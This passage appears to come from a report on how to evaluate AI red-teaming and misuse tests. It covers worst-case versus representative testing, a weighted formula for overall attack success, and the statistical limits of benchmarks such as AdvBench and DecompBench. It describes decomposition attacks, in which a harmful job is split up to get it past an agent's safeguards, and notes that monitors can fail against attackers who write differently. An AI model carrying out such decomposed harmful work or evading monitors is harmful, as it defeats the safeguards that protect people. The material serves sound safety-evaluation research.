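Results from human testers also depend on who takes part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners who send the same attack repeatedly, so an average over all of them understates what a skilled person can do. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 security challenges and found that automated approaches were becoming dominant. The participants were security researchers, not criminals, but a test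 with only hand-typed messages could soon be less realistic than one with an attacker model.

### When a possible attack is enough

How realistic a test needs to be depends on the claim it has to support. A worst-case test checks whether anyone covered by the threat model could get past the safeguards, and one working attack is enough to show that someone could. If the robot moves the red crate when the order is written backwards, its rule can fail, even if no thief has ever written an order that way. The attacker's goal must still be worth preventing, and the attack must not depend on knowledge or access that a real attacker would lack. The wording and steps can be as strange as the tester likes, because an attacker could copy them.

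An estimate of how often misuse succeeds needs a representative test. If attackers use k different methods, the overall success rate is

F = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where wᵢ is the share of attempts that use method i and sᵢ is that method's success rate. Suppose 95% of thieves give the robot one blunt order, which works 1% of the time, and 5% divide the job, which works 60% of the time. The overall rate is about 4%. If the share who divide the job rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 13%, although the robot has not changed. Benchmarks measure the success rates, but only records of real attempts can supply the shares.

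Developers often need to know the worst case more than the typical one. Vaccaro and colleagues note that research on malicious use has to focus on what determined bad actors can achieve, whereas most research on working with AI concerns the average user. A 68% success rate on DecompBench is strong evidence that a capable decomposer can get harmful work out of the tested agent in that environment, but it does not mean that 68% of real attempts would succeed.

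Realism also matters when builders use the conversations to train or tune a monitor. The monitor might learn to recognise the decomposer's tidy style instead of the attack, and then miss attackers who write differently.

A test in which no attack succeeds is harder to interpret. Treating AdvBench's 520 prompts as independent, Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 1% of such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass them all 59.4% of the time. By the same calculation, an agent that completed none of DecompBench's 253 divided tasks could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The true limit would be higher because many of the tasks share a seed.

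These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. A model could pass every test prompt and still fail often in use if its failures involve requests the test rarely or never includes. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But nearly all the real queries were presumably ordinary, so the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

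Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one attempt, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A failed campaign is good evidence of safety only if the same attacker would usually beat an unsafe model and usually fail against a safe one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attacker beats unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, so one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the attacker instead beats safe models 85% of the time, even five failures cut the odds by less than that one failure did. Testers would therefore need to run their attacker on a model known to be unsafe and one known to be acceptable, and report both success rates.
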